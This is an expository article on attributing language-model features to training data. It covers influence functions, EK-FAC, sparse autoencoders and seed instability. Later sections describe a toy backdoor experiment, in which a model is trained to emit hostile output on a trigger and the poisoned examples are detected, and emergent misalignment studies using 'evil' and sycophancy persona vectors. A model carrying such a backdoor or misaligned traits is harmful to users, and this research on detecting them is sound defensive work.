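# Tracing Training Data to Model Features When Both the Scores and the Features Change Between Runs

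## Influence scores, sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which training documents gave a model some property. The property may be an output, such as a sentence a language model wrote. It may also be something inside the model, such as a neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), or a feature (a characteristic of the text that the model appears to represent in its internal activity).

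*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) gives a small example using Pythia-70M, an open language model with about 70 million parameters. It ranks passages of the model's training text by their estimated influence on two features. The top passages for feature 9500 are full of mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and those for feature 31939 are full of line breaks.

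Suppose an analyst publishes the ten documents most responsible for feature 9500, which represents LaTeX, and a colleague repeats the work from scratch with the same documents and settings but new random seeds. The colleague's feature 9500 will almost certainly represent something else, because the numbering is arbitrary. The new run may produce one LaTeX feature, several narrower ones, or none. Even if there is a clear counterpart, its top ten documents may be different. How much of the original list came from the training data and how much from the random seeds depends on how the scores and features are produced.

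### The influence function

Attribution aims to determine how a model would differ if a document had carried a different weight in training. The direct method is to retrain the model without the document, once for every document of interest. This is far too expensive for a large language model, as Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains for a general audience. Influence functions instead estimate the difference from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, trace the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s and its introduction to deep learning to 2017.

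The derivation is short. Write $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on document $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, a number that is high when the model predicts the document badly. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss $R(\theta)$ over all $N$ documents as small as possible. Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters move to

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) \right].$$

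At a minimum the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

For a small $\epsilon$ the parameters move only a little, and a first-order expansion around the old optimum is good enough. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ drops out because $\hat\theta$ was itself a minimum. What remains is

$$H\,(\hat\theta(\epsilon) - \hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\theta(\epsilon) - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

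Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. It describes the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the slope along one parameter changes as another parameter moves.

An analyst rarely cares about the parameters themselves. The interest is in some number computed from the model, the target function $f(\theta)$. It could be the log-probability of a sentence, or the average strength with which a feature responds to a set of test passages. The chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a movement of $f$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence score:

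$$I(z, f) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta), \qquad \text{at } \theta = \hat\theta.$$

From right to left, the first factor, $-\nabla L(z, \theta)$, is the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks this movement in directions where the loss on the rest of the corpus curves sharply and enlarges it where the loss curves little. The last factor, $\nabla f(\theta)$, measures how much the target changes with each parameter.

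For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$. The target rises by 3 for each unit of $\theta$, the document's loss falls by 2 for each unit, and the curvature is 4, so the score is $-(3)(-2)/4 = 1.5$. Adding one extra copy of the document to a corpus of a million corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/1{,}000{,}000$, so it would raise the target by about 0.0000015. Deleting the document would lower the target by the same amount. Ordinary differences between two training runs could easily hide an effect of that size.

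A positive score means that giving the document more weight raises $f$. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), $f$ is the loss on a test example, so a positive score marks a harmful document. If $f$ is instead the strength of a feature, a positive score marks a document that supports that feature.

The hard part to compute is $H^{-1}$. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, which for Pythia-70M means about $5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, and the time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. $H$ may also have no inverse, because a large network has many equally good parameter settings, which can make $H$ singular. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, so some of the curvature can be negative. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, a closely related matrix that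 never has negative curvature, and add a small constant $\lambda$, the damping, along its diagonal so that an inverse exists. They then use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It replaces each layer's block of $G$ with a product of two small matrices, one estimated from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full block has some 69 billion entries, while each of the small matrices has 262,144. The product tends to get the main directions of curvature about right but the amount of curvature along them wrong, so EK-FAC keeps the directions and re-estimates the amounts from sampled gradients. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

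Replacing $H$ with the damped $G$ also changes what the score approximates. It now approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit document $z$ slightly better, with a penalty for moving its outputs or parameters far from where they were, rather than the effect of a full retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found influence functions to be a poor match to real retraining, and they expect the method to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit. A score taken from a finished model therefore describes how an existing feature would shift, which is related to, but not the same as, which documents created the feature.

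The derivation also assumes a single best $\hat\theta$, another condition that a language model does not satisfy. The final parameters depend on the initial weights and the order of the documents, and the formula evaluates all three factors at those parameters. Two training runs on the same data therefore give different scores, even if the target function is defined identically in both.

### Sparse autoencoders

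Some target functions, such as the log-probability of a given sentence, carry over easily from one model to another. A feature is different, because somebody has to find it first. Single neurons are poor candidates, since many respond to several unrelated kinds of text. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation of the language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary. An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, puts the compute needed at orders of magnitude below that of training the language model. The only data needed are unlabelled activations.

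An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$,

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $a$ has one entry for each unit of the SAE. These units are the latents. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, which detects it in the activation, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which writes it back. The function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $a$ from going negative and, in some designs, sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases of the SAE, while the language model stays frozen, to minimise

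$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i a_i.$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The second term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. A larger $\alpha$ makes the activations sparser. The main alternative, TopK, sets $\alpha$ to zero and enforces sparsity through $\sigma$, which keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) mostly uses TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, of which 64 can be active on a token.

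The choice of rule affects the numbers used in attribution. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a test that keeps the set of active latents fixed and optimises their strengths. The optimised strengths were higher on average for SAEs with an L1 penalty, a sign that the penalty had been lowering them, but not for TopK SAEs. A later audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), repeats the test and finds an average correction of nearly a quarter for L1 and again no change in the average for TopK. An analyst who uses an L1 latent's activation as the target function is therefore measuring a value that is biased downward. TopK avoids this bias, but it keeps only the $K$ strongest latents on each token, so each latent's activation depends on which others are in the dictionary.

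A latent is a unit of a particular SAE, while a feature is the property of the text that someone takes that latent to represent, usually after reading the passages that activate it most.

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) shows this with a shuffled copy of an SAE. Rearranging the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves each latent's two directions, the SAE's function and its loss unchanged, but index 9500 now refers to a different latent. Training favours no particular order, so the random initial weights determine it. The same is true of the neurons in a feed-forward layer of the language model. Comparing two runs therefore requires a rule for matching each latent in one run to its counterpart in the other, such as the angle between their decoder directions.

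A good matching rule can completely undo a reordering of latents, but runs also differ in which latents they learn. The SAE loss is non-convex, with many local optima, and Paulo and Belrose found that a large share of latents in one run have no close counterpart in the next.

### Where the random choices enter

From the first training step to the list of ten documents, the pipeline contains five separate random choices.

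- The initial weights of the language model.
- The order in which the language model sees its training documents.
- The initial weights of the SAE. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), as in many TopK designs, the decoder starts out as the transpose of the encoder, so one random draw settles both.
- The activations that the SAE trains on, and their order.
- Sampling inside the attribution method. EK-FAC estimates its small matrices from batches of data and draws the labels for its gradients from the model's own predictions. Chen and colleagues fit the curvature on a subset of the training set. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that LiSSA, an older iterative way to handle $H^{-1}$, estimates the curvature from small random batches, which adds variance. And since Grosse and colleagues could afford to search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, some highly influential documents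 probably never had a chance to appear on their lists.

The two choices about the language model make up the model seed. Chen and colleagues held it fixed when they retrained Pythia models with selected documents removed or duplicated, keeping the original random seeds and data order. The comparison isolates the effect of the documents for one particular model seed.

Each training run of an SAE is a dictionary run, and papers differ in what they vary between these runs. Paulo and Belrose changed only the initial weights and trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed determines both the initial weights and the text samples used for training and evaluation. A claim that SAEs agree or disagree "across seeds" can therefore refer to one random choice or two. The settings that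 an analyst picks deliberately, such as $K$, the size of the dictionary or the damping $\lambda$, are separate from this random variation. They also change the results, but a colleague can copy them.

Some of the five choices also affect later steps in the analysis. An SAE trains on the activations of one model, so a new model seed changes the SAE's training data even if the SAE keeps its own seed. Retraining the SAE does not change the language model, so in the general formula only $f$ changes, while $H$ and $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ stay the same. A colleague who wants to check the analyst's list can therefore start again at the attribution step, the SAE or the language model, but must redo everything that follows from that point.

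The compute required rises steeply along that sequence, and there is less evidence for the more expensive steps. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on a single layer of GPT-2 for their main experiment. Very few groups could afford to train a language model 96 times, let alone train new dictionaries and compute new influence scores for each run.

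## How training documents are attributed to a head, neuron or latent

Chen and colleagues apply the influence formula to components inside a language model. They define their method, Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA), for attention heads, neurons and SAE latents, but ran retraining experiments only on the heads.

### Choosing a metric, a probe and a set of weights

Most of those experiments concern induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a passage contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next.

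To trace an induction head, an analyst first needs a monitoring metric to identify the head and when it formed. Chen and colleagues draw a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens, repeat it once, and measure how much each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed it in the first. They average this over 100 sequences. Early in training the score is near 0.1, which is noise. The head forms during the steps when the score rises to between 0.4 and 0.5, and the analysis covers only training data from around those steps.

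Next comes the probe function, which takes the place of $f$ in the influence formula. It can be the same number as the metric. For induction heads it is not, because attending to the right token achieves little unless the head also writes something useful into the model's activations. The probe therefore measures how strongly the head pushes the model towards the correct continuation. For each position $t$ in a repeated random sequence, let $\rho(t)$ be the latest earlier position that holds the same token. The token after it, $y_t = x_{\rho(t)+1}$, is the one that the head should copy. Averaged over $M$ sequences, the probe is

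$$f_{\text{ind}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_t \langle r_t,\, W_U[:, y_t] \rangle .$$

Here $r_t$ is the head's output at position $t$ in sequence $m$, and $W_U[:, y_t]$ is the direction that raises the model's score for token $y_t$. For example, in the sequence "k q m k q m", the copy target at the second k is q, and the probe's sum includes how much the head raises the model's score for q at that position.

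The last choice is the parameter subspace $\theta_{\text{sub}}$, the weights that belong to the component. An attention head in Pythia-70M has four matrices (query, key, value and output) with 512 by 64 entries each, or about 131,000 weights out of some 70 million. MDA treats the rest of the model as fixed. The score for a training document $z$ is then

$$I_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z, \theta)^\top\, \hat{H}_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}(\theta).$$

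This is the general formula with the probe as its target and every gradient restricted to the component's own weights. The matrix $\hat{H}$ is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature for those weights alone. The analyst multiplies the inverse of $\hat{H}$ by the probe's gradient once, then takes the dot product of the resulting vector with each document's loss gradient and ranks the documents by these dot products.

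Chen and colleagues propose these settings for different components:

| Component | Probe function | Weights in the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Push towards the copy target on repeated random sequences | Query, key, value and output matrices |
| Previous-token head | Attention to the preceding token on random sequences | Query and key matrices |
| Neuron | Activation on trigger inputs | The neuron's input and output weights |
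| SAE latent | Activation on trigger inputs, or quality of reconstruction | The latent's encoder and decoder directions |

Trigger inputs are texts that contain whatever the neuron or latent supposedly responds to. For the heads, the query and key matrices share one curvature estimate because attention depends on their product, so changing one alters the effect of changing the other. The value and output matrices of an induction head each have their own estimate, and the total score is the sum of the scores from these three estimates.

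Working in a small subspace saves a lot of compute. Scoring took 11.6 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M and 384 for OLMo-2-7B, an open model with about 500 times as many parameters. The small subspace also limits what the score can detect. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers, so some documents may help an induction head only indirectly, by improving a head that feeds it. MDA does not count this indirect influence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the omission and argue that adding up influence along the whole path would add noise and make it impossible to tell which head a document had affected.

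### Retraining tests on Pythia

An influence score is a prediction about training, so the natural check is to train again. Chen and colleagues did this for four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, once for induction heads and once for previous-token heads. They scored every sample (a stretch of training text) in a range of steps around the formation of the head, without subsampling, and took roughly the top tenth. For the induction heads the numbers were:

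| Model | Training steps scored | Samples scored | Samples selected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1000–1999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% |
| 31M | 0–1199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 9.8% |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 duplicated, 80,000 deleted | 12.2%, 9.8% |

The paper gives 10% as the upper limit, which the duplication run for the largest model slightly exceeds.

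Chen and colleagues deleted samples by masking their gradients, so that the model did not learn from them, and duplicated samples by inserting copies at a chosen step. Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, while deleting the same number of random samples made almost no difference. Duplicating the selected samples made the heads form earlier than duplicating random ones. In the 70M and 160M models, the induction score dipped after the insertion before it rose, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of faster formation.

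Induction heads are likely to benefit from repetitive text, so a simple search for repeated phrases might have found the same samples. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a stricter control, matched to the selected samples on repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy and domain. The samples chosen by MDA still had the larger effect. MDA selected less effective samples when it used a probe that measured only where the head attends and ignored what it writes.

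This is good evidence that the scores pick out data that affects the heads, but weaker evidence that they identify the documents responsible for a head's existence. The deletion and duplication runs both reached about the same induction score, so the selected samples mostly affected how early the head formed. In another run, the induction score still rose noticeably with 95% of the samples in the window masked. It also didn't seem to matter which high-scoring samples the model saw. Samples from steps 1000 to 1100 or 1900 to 2000 worked as substitutes for those from steps 1400 to 1500, and high-scoring samples for one induction head also strengthened others.

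Chen and colleagues also used a language model to extract patterns from the 2,000 top samples for Pythia-14M and to write programs that generate artificial text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% across the four models, for example from 0.304 to 0.352 in the 70M model. These results suggest that the head depends on a kind of text that is common in the training corpus, and that any particular document is replaceable.

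These tests moved tens of thousands of samples at a time, so they show that the top tenth of the ranking, taken together, matters more than a random tenth. They don't establish that a published list of ten documents contains the most influential ones. Retraining at this scale can't check whether document 10 matters more than document 1,000, because the effect of one document is far too small to detect. Chen and colleagues report that top rankings overlap strongly across random seeds, but a stable ranking could still be wrong.

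Targeting a single head can also be misleading. In Pythia-160M, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head lost 0.26 of its induction score. An analyst who followed only that head would see a large loss, although other heads may have made up for it.

### Which weights move when the target is an SAE latent

The SAE results had no comparable test. For the LaTeX and line-break features of Pythia-70M, Chen and colleagues presented a handful of top-ranked passages as a preliminary, qualitative check. They did not retrain anything for these features or compare the passages with a random selection.

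Taken literally, MDA's formula gives every document a score of zero for a latent. The formula uses the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights in the subspace. For a head, that loss is the next-token loss, which depends on the head's weights. For a latent, the subspace consists of its encoder and decoder directions, which belong to a separate network trained after the language model. The language model's next-token loss does not depend on these directions, so its gradient with respect to them is zero.

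Chen and colleagues must therefore have differentiated something else, but they don't say what. They may have used the SAE's reconstruction loss, or the next-token loss of a model in which the SAE's output replaces the original activation, so that reconstruction errors affect the prediction. In both cases, only the SAE's weights change, not the language model's. The passages might then explain how further training would change the SAE's LaTeX latent, but they would not explain how the language model learned to represent LaTeX.

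The algebra for the reconstruction loss shows what such a score rewards. Take a TopK SAE and one latent with encoder direction $w$ and decoder direction $d$. On a training token with activation $x$, let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. If the latent is active on that token, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$ is $-2(e \cdot d)\,x$. If the latent is inactive, the gradient is zero. Let the target be the latent's activation on a test token $x'$ where it is active. The gradient of the target with respect to $w$ is then simply $x'$. Treating the curvature as the same in every direction, the score is

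$$I = 2\,(e \cdot d)\,(x \cdot x').$$

A training token scores highly if it resembles the test token and the SAE currently reconstructs too little along the latent's direction $d$. A token that strongly activates the latent still contributes nothing if the reconstruction along $d$ is already right, because the reconstruction error $e$ then satisfies $e \cdot d = 0$.

A document on which the latent never fires, however, scores zero within this subspace. This also holds if the analyst uses the next-token loss of the modified model, and if the SAE uses ReLU instead of TopK. A LaTeX latent will therefore produce a list of LaTeX passages almost regardless of how good the method is, and readers cannot tell from the published examples whether the ranking is good or no better than an ordinary search for activating text.

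This ambiguity about the loss arises because researchers use the phrase "the documents that influenced this feature" when asking at least three different questions. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the language model, $\phi$ the weights of the SAE, and $f(\theta, \phi)$ the latent's average activation on some test passages.

- **The frozen-direction question.** How do the language model's training documents move its activations along a direction that stays fixed? The documents change $\theta$, and $\phi$ does not move. The score is $-\nabla_\theta f^\top H_\theta^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$, where $L$ is the next-token loss.
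- **The dictionary-training question.** How do the documents used to train the SAE shape one of its latents? They change $\phi$, and $\theta$ does not move. The score is $-\nabla_\phi f^\top H_\phi^{-1} \nabla_\phi L_{\text{SAE}}(z)$, where $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss of the SAE.
- **The refitting question.** How would the language model's training documents change the latent if somebody trained the SAE again on the altered model? The documents change $\theta$, which changes the activations that the SAE learns from, which in turn changes $\phi$.

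A document can matter for one of these questions and not for another. Suppose a mathematics paper is in the pretraining corpus but not in the SAE's training data. The language model may have learned a good deal about LaTeX from the paper, and the paper could score highly on the frozen-direction question. It is not a candidate for the dictionary-training question, because it played no direct part in training the existing SAE.

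Rerunning dictionary training with different random choices changes only the target when the direction is frozen. When the question is about dictionary training itself, the curvature and the documents' gradients also come from the SAE, so a new run changes every term in the formula. MDA's experiments on heads don't depend on a dictionary run, since the target and the weights that change both belong to the language model.

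### Attribution to a frozen direction

The clearest treatment of the frozen-direction question comes from Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*. Their motivation was a weakness of ordinary influence functions: if the target is the loss on one test response, the top documents often share its wording and not its meaning. They replace that loss with the model's activation along a concept vector $v$, a direction at layer $\ell$ that stands for some trait or topic:

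$$f_v(x; \theta) = \langle v,\, a_\ell(x; \theta) \rangle, \qquad I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The vector $a_\ell(x; \theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for input $x$. The minus sign matches the earlier formulas, though Kowal and colleagues leave it out.

The direction can come from an SAE or from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations. Each SAE latent has both an encoder and a decoder direction. With the encoder direction, the gradient of $f_v$ matches that of the latent's activation wherever the latent is active, but $f_v$ still changes on tokens where the latent is off. The decoder direction gives a different projection. Two analysts who choose different directions for the same latent could therefore get different rankings, even with no randomness involved.

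Kowal and colleagues also derive a series of cheaper scores. If $J$ denotes the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters, the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta f_v = J_{\text{test}}^\top v$ for the concept and $J_{\text{train}}^\top \nabla_a L(z)$ for the part of the loss gradient that passes through layer $\ell$. Replacing the curvature with the identity matrix leaves

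$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top M\, \nabla_a L(z), \qquad M = J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top.$$

The matrix $M$ describes how a parameter update that shifts the activation on the training example also shifts it on the test example. The next step sets $M$ to the identity as well, which removes the test input from the formula. The formula then measures how much learning from the document pushes the document's own activation along $v$.

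Even this needs a gradient for each document. The projection difference replaces the gradient with a comparison of two activations, one for the response in the training data and one for the response that the model would have given by itself:

$$I_{\text{pd}}(z) = v^\top \left[ a(x, y) - a(x, y') \right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response in the data and $y'$ is the model's own response. The vector filter also drops $y'$ and ranks documents by $v^\top a(x, y)$, so it only searches for the documents that most activate the concept. None of these replacements comes with an error bound, so they can only be justified by how well they work.

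For 1,000 training examples, the projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. The Concept Influence figure excludes the time needed to estimate and invert the curvature.

For the main test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or wrong arithmetic. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model misbehave on unrelated prompts, which is called emergent misalignment. As concept vectors they used persona vectors, which are directions that track a character trait, here "evil" or sycophancy. They ranked the fine-tuning examples, removed those at the top or bottom, fine-tuned again, and had another language model grade the new model's answers for the trait. The grader was given only text,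 so the grading did not depend on the vector used for the ranking.

With Qwen and the "evil" trait, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Models trained on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often behaved much worse than models trained on everything. For sycophancy, the projection difference beat Concept Influence on the opinion and medical data. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the training examples look nothing like the behaviour. This failure shows that the documents that most activate a direction can differ from those that most strengthen it.

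The ranking of methods changed on more ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn instruction following from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same 67 with an "evil" score of 0.8, the best result of any method. So the most elaborate score is not always the most useful for filtering data.

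On three of the four misalignment datasets, scores from Concept Influence, which targets a persona vector, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 with scores from ordinary influence functions, which target a loss. Both methods used the same kind of curvature estimate on the same documents, which suggests that the ranking depends substantially on the target. A new dictionary run also changes the target, but the new target is usually closer to the original than a persona vector is to a loss.

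In the experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, SAE latents serve only to sort the training data into groups by topic, a smaller role than the general description suggests. Kowal and colleagues add up the influence within each group, and the top group under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top group under ordinary influence functions. That ratio means little because the scores have different units: Concept Influence targets a projection onto a vector, while ordinary influence functions target a loss. Removing whole groups and fine-tuning again is a fairer comparison, and Concept Influence did better there too.

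Kowal and colleagues attributed training examples to dictionary latents in a toy experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They fine-tuned the model to produce hostile output whenever a trigger string appeared. They then trained several crosscoders (relatives of the SAE that read several layers at once), found the latents whose directions changed most during fine-tuning, and ranked the training examples by their influence on those latents. The ranking separated backdoored from clean examples well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This is an easy case, because one could probably find the same examples just by checking which ones activate a latent that responds to the trigger.

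*Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) uses latents to divide up each training example's influence on the loss on a test question. Yu and colleagues insert an SAE into a fine-tuned model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, hold all layers before it fixed, and let only the later layers respond to the training data. The share of latent $j$ is its activation on the training example multiplied by the effect of that activation on the example's gradient. Removing the 50 to 100 latents with the most influence damaged the model's answers much more than removing the most active ones. The method can indicate which latents carry a document's influence to an answer, but not where those latents came from, and Yu and colleagues caution that their scores may miss the formation of features.

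### Attribution to the documents that trained the dictionary

The dictionary-training question has received less attention. An informal project from December 2025 studied it using Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a public SAE with 16,384 latents trained on the model's third layer. The author applied EK-FAC to the SAE's encoder and scored 10,000 documents from the Pile, a public text collection that the author treated as the SAE's training data. The attribution target was the latent's highest activation in a document, measured on the documents that activated the latent most.

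For each of 20 latents, the author compared the 200 most influential documents with the 200 most activating ones using the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged 0.468, with a spread of 0.190 across latents. An index of 0.468 means that about 128 of the 200 documents are on both lists. The author gives the level expected by chance as 0.02, but it should be about 0.01, because two random sets of 200 out of 10,000 share 4 documents on average, and $4/396 \approx 0.01$.

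The larger problem, as the author points out, is circularity, because the most activating documents both define the target and serve as the standard of comparison. In the simplified score above, the term $x \cdot x'$ is large when the training token resembles the test token, and many of the training documents here are also test documents, so some overlap is built in. The author also expects the overlap to shrink in a larger pool, where more documents would be candidates for the top 200 places.

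The overlap may also have a second source. According to the project's log, an early version of the code used the sum of squared latent activations in place of the SAE's real training loss. The gradient of that sum with respect to a latent's encoder direction is proportional to the latent's activation, so documents that activate the latent more strongly would get larger scores. If the final scores still used this stand-in, their agreement with the most activating documents is very weak evidence about training. The variation between latents is probably more informative than the average, since the two lists had little in common for some of the 20 latents.

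A follow-up experiment avoided the circularity by using a target that needs no test documents, the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of two latents. For 50 pairs of latents, it used the reconstruction loss on 1,000 documents to estimate which documents push the two directions together and which pull them apart. In a few pairs, both latents fired on the same tokens in the documents that pushed them together and on different tokens in the documents that pulled them apart. This was the expected pattern, but it did not hold up across the 50 pairs as a whole. Identifying these documents matters for the study of unstable features because a pair of latents in one dictionary run may correspond to a single latent in another, but the evidence so far is limited to a few suggestive cases.

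A claim like "these documents gave the model its LaTeX feature" most naturally raises the refitting question, which none of these studies answers. A direct test would extend the retraining experiments on Pythia by removing the documents, retraining the language model, training a new SAE on its activations, and looking for the LaTeX latent. If the latent is weaker or missing, the cause could be the removal of the documents or a different outcome of the SAE's own training. Separating the two would require training several SAEs on both the original and the retrained model, and a rule for deciding which latent in each SAE, if any, corresponds to the original LaTeX latent.

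## How influence scores change when the model is retrained

An attribution for an SAE latent can change between runs because the language model changed or because the latent did. An ordinary target, such as the loss on a fixed sentence, is defined the same way in every run, so if two runs rank the training documents differently, the difference must come from the model or from sampling inside the attribution method.

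### Why the scores move

Let $I_s(z)$ be the damped influence score of document $z$ in the model trained with seed $s$. The two gradients and the curvature matrix in the formula depend on the seed, and only the damping $\lambda$ stays the same. For example, the document's gradient depends on how well the model already predicts the document. If one run has memorised it, $\nabla L$ and the score are both close to zero in that run.

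Influence scores change between runs because the second run reaches a different solution. If it learned the same network with its neurons shuffled, the gradients and the curvature matrix would contain the same entries in a new order, and the scores would stay the same.

Even a slightly different solution can change a score a lot. In coordinates that follow the directions of curvature, the score is a sum with one term per direction,

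$$I_s(z) = -\sum_i \frac{a_i b_i}{h_i + \lambda},$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature along direction $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the components of the target's gradient and the document's gradient. Some terms are positive and others negative, and for most documents they nearly cancel. Suppose the positive terms add up to 10.2 and the negative ones to −10.0, which gives a score of 0.2. If the next seed makes the negative total 3% larger, the score becomes −0.1, and a document that seemed to support the target now seems to oppose it.

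Directions with little curvature also make the scores less stable, because the formula divides by $h_i$. If the curvature along some direction is 0.001 in one run and 0.002 in the next, then without damping its contribution halves. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the divisor only rises from 0.011 to 0.012, and the contribution falls by about 8%. Heavier damping therefore gives steadier scores, but it does so by ignoring some of the curvature the method was supposed to account for.

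### Early measurements on small networks

The first doubts about influence scores concerned their accuracy. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the scores with the results of further training. The experiments began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The scores' rank correlation with those results was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it was not. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower for deeper networks.

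Basu and colleagues did not study the effect of random seeds. On the Iris dataset, they started each retraining from the finished model's parameters, so the initial weights were always the same. They listed different initialisations among the possible causes of trouble, and noticed that on ImageNet, a large image collection, even the results of retraining were noisy.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, varied the random choices directly. They trained small convolutional networks (a standard design for images) to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images, and As from Bs, using about 800. They then scored every training image's influence on each of 200 test images. They did this with four sets of initial weights and a fixed data order, then with four data orders, giving six pairs of runs each time. The table shows the average agreement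 between two runs on the digits. Two top tenths chosen at random would overlap by 10% on average.

| Method | Rank correlation, new initial weights | Overlap of top tenth | Rank correlation, new data order | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% | 0.95 | 79% |
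| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 59% | 0.77 | 82% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 | 55% | 0.96 | 71% |

Grad-Dot is the dot product of the training image's and test image's gradients. Grad-Cos is the cosine of the angle between them. TracIn adds up the dot products over several saved checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.

The first row matters most because leave-one-out retraining involves no approximation. K and Søgaard removed one image, retrained from the same initial weights, and measured the change in test loss. When they repeated this with different initial weights, they got an almost unrelated ranking. An influence function that perfectly predicted the leave-one-out result for each run would therefore have been just as unstable.

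Influence function scores are uncorrelated between runs, yet their overlap is well above chance, which is odd. This could happen if some pairs of runs agree and others produce nearly reversed rankings, so that the correlations average to zero. K and Søgaard computed the exact inverse of the Hessian and found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot, so reversals are at least plausible.

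Both tasks were very easy, with accuracies between 95% and 100%. Removing one of several hundred similar zeros probably has almost no effect on such a classifier, so the leave-one-out scores may be mostly noise. Language modelling is harder, but a single document is also a much smaller part of the training data.

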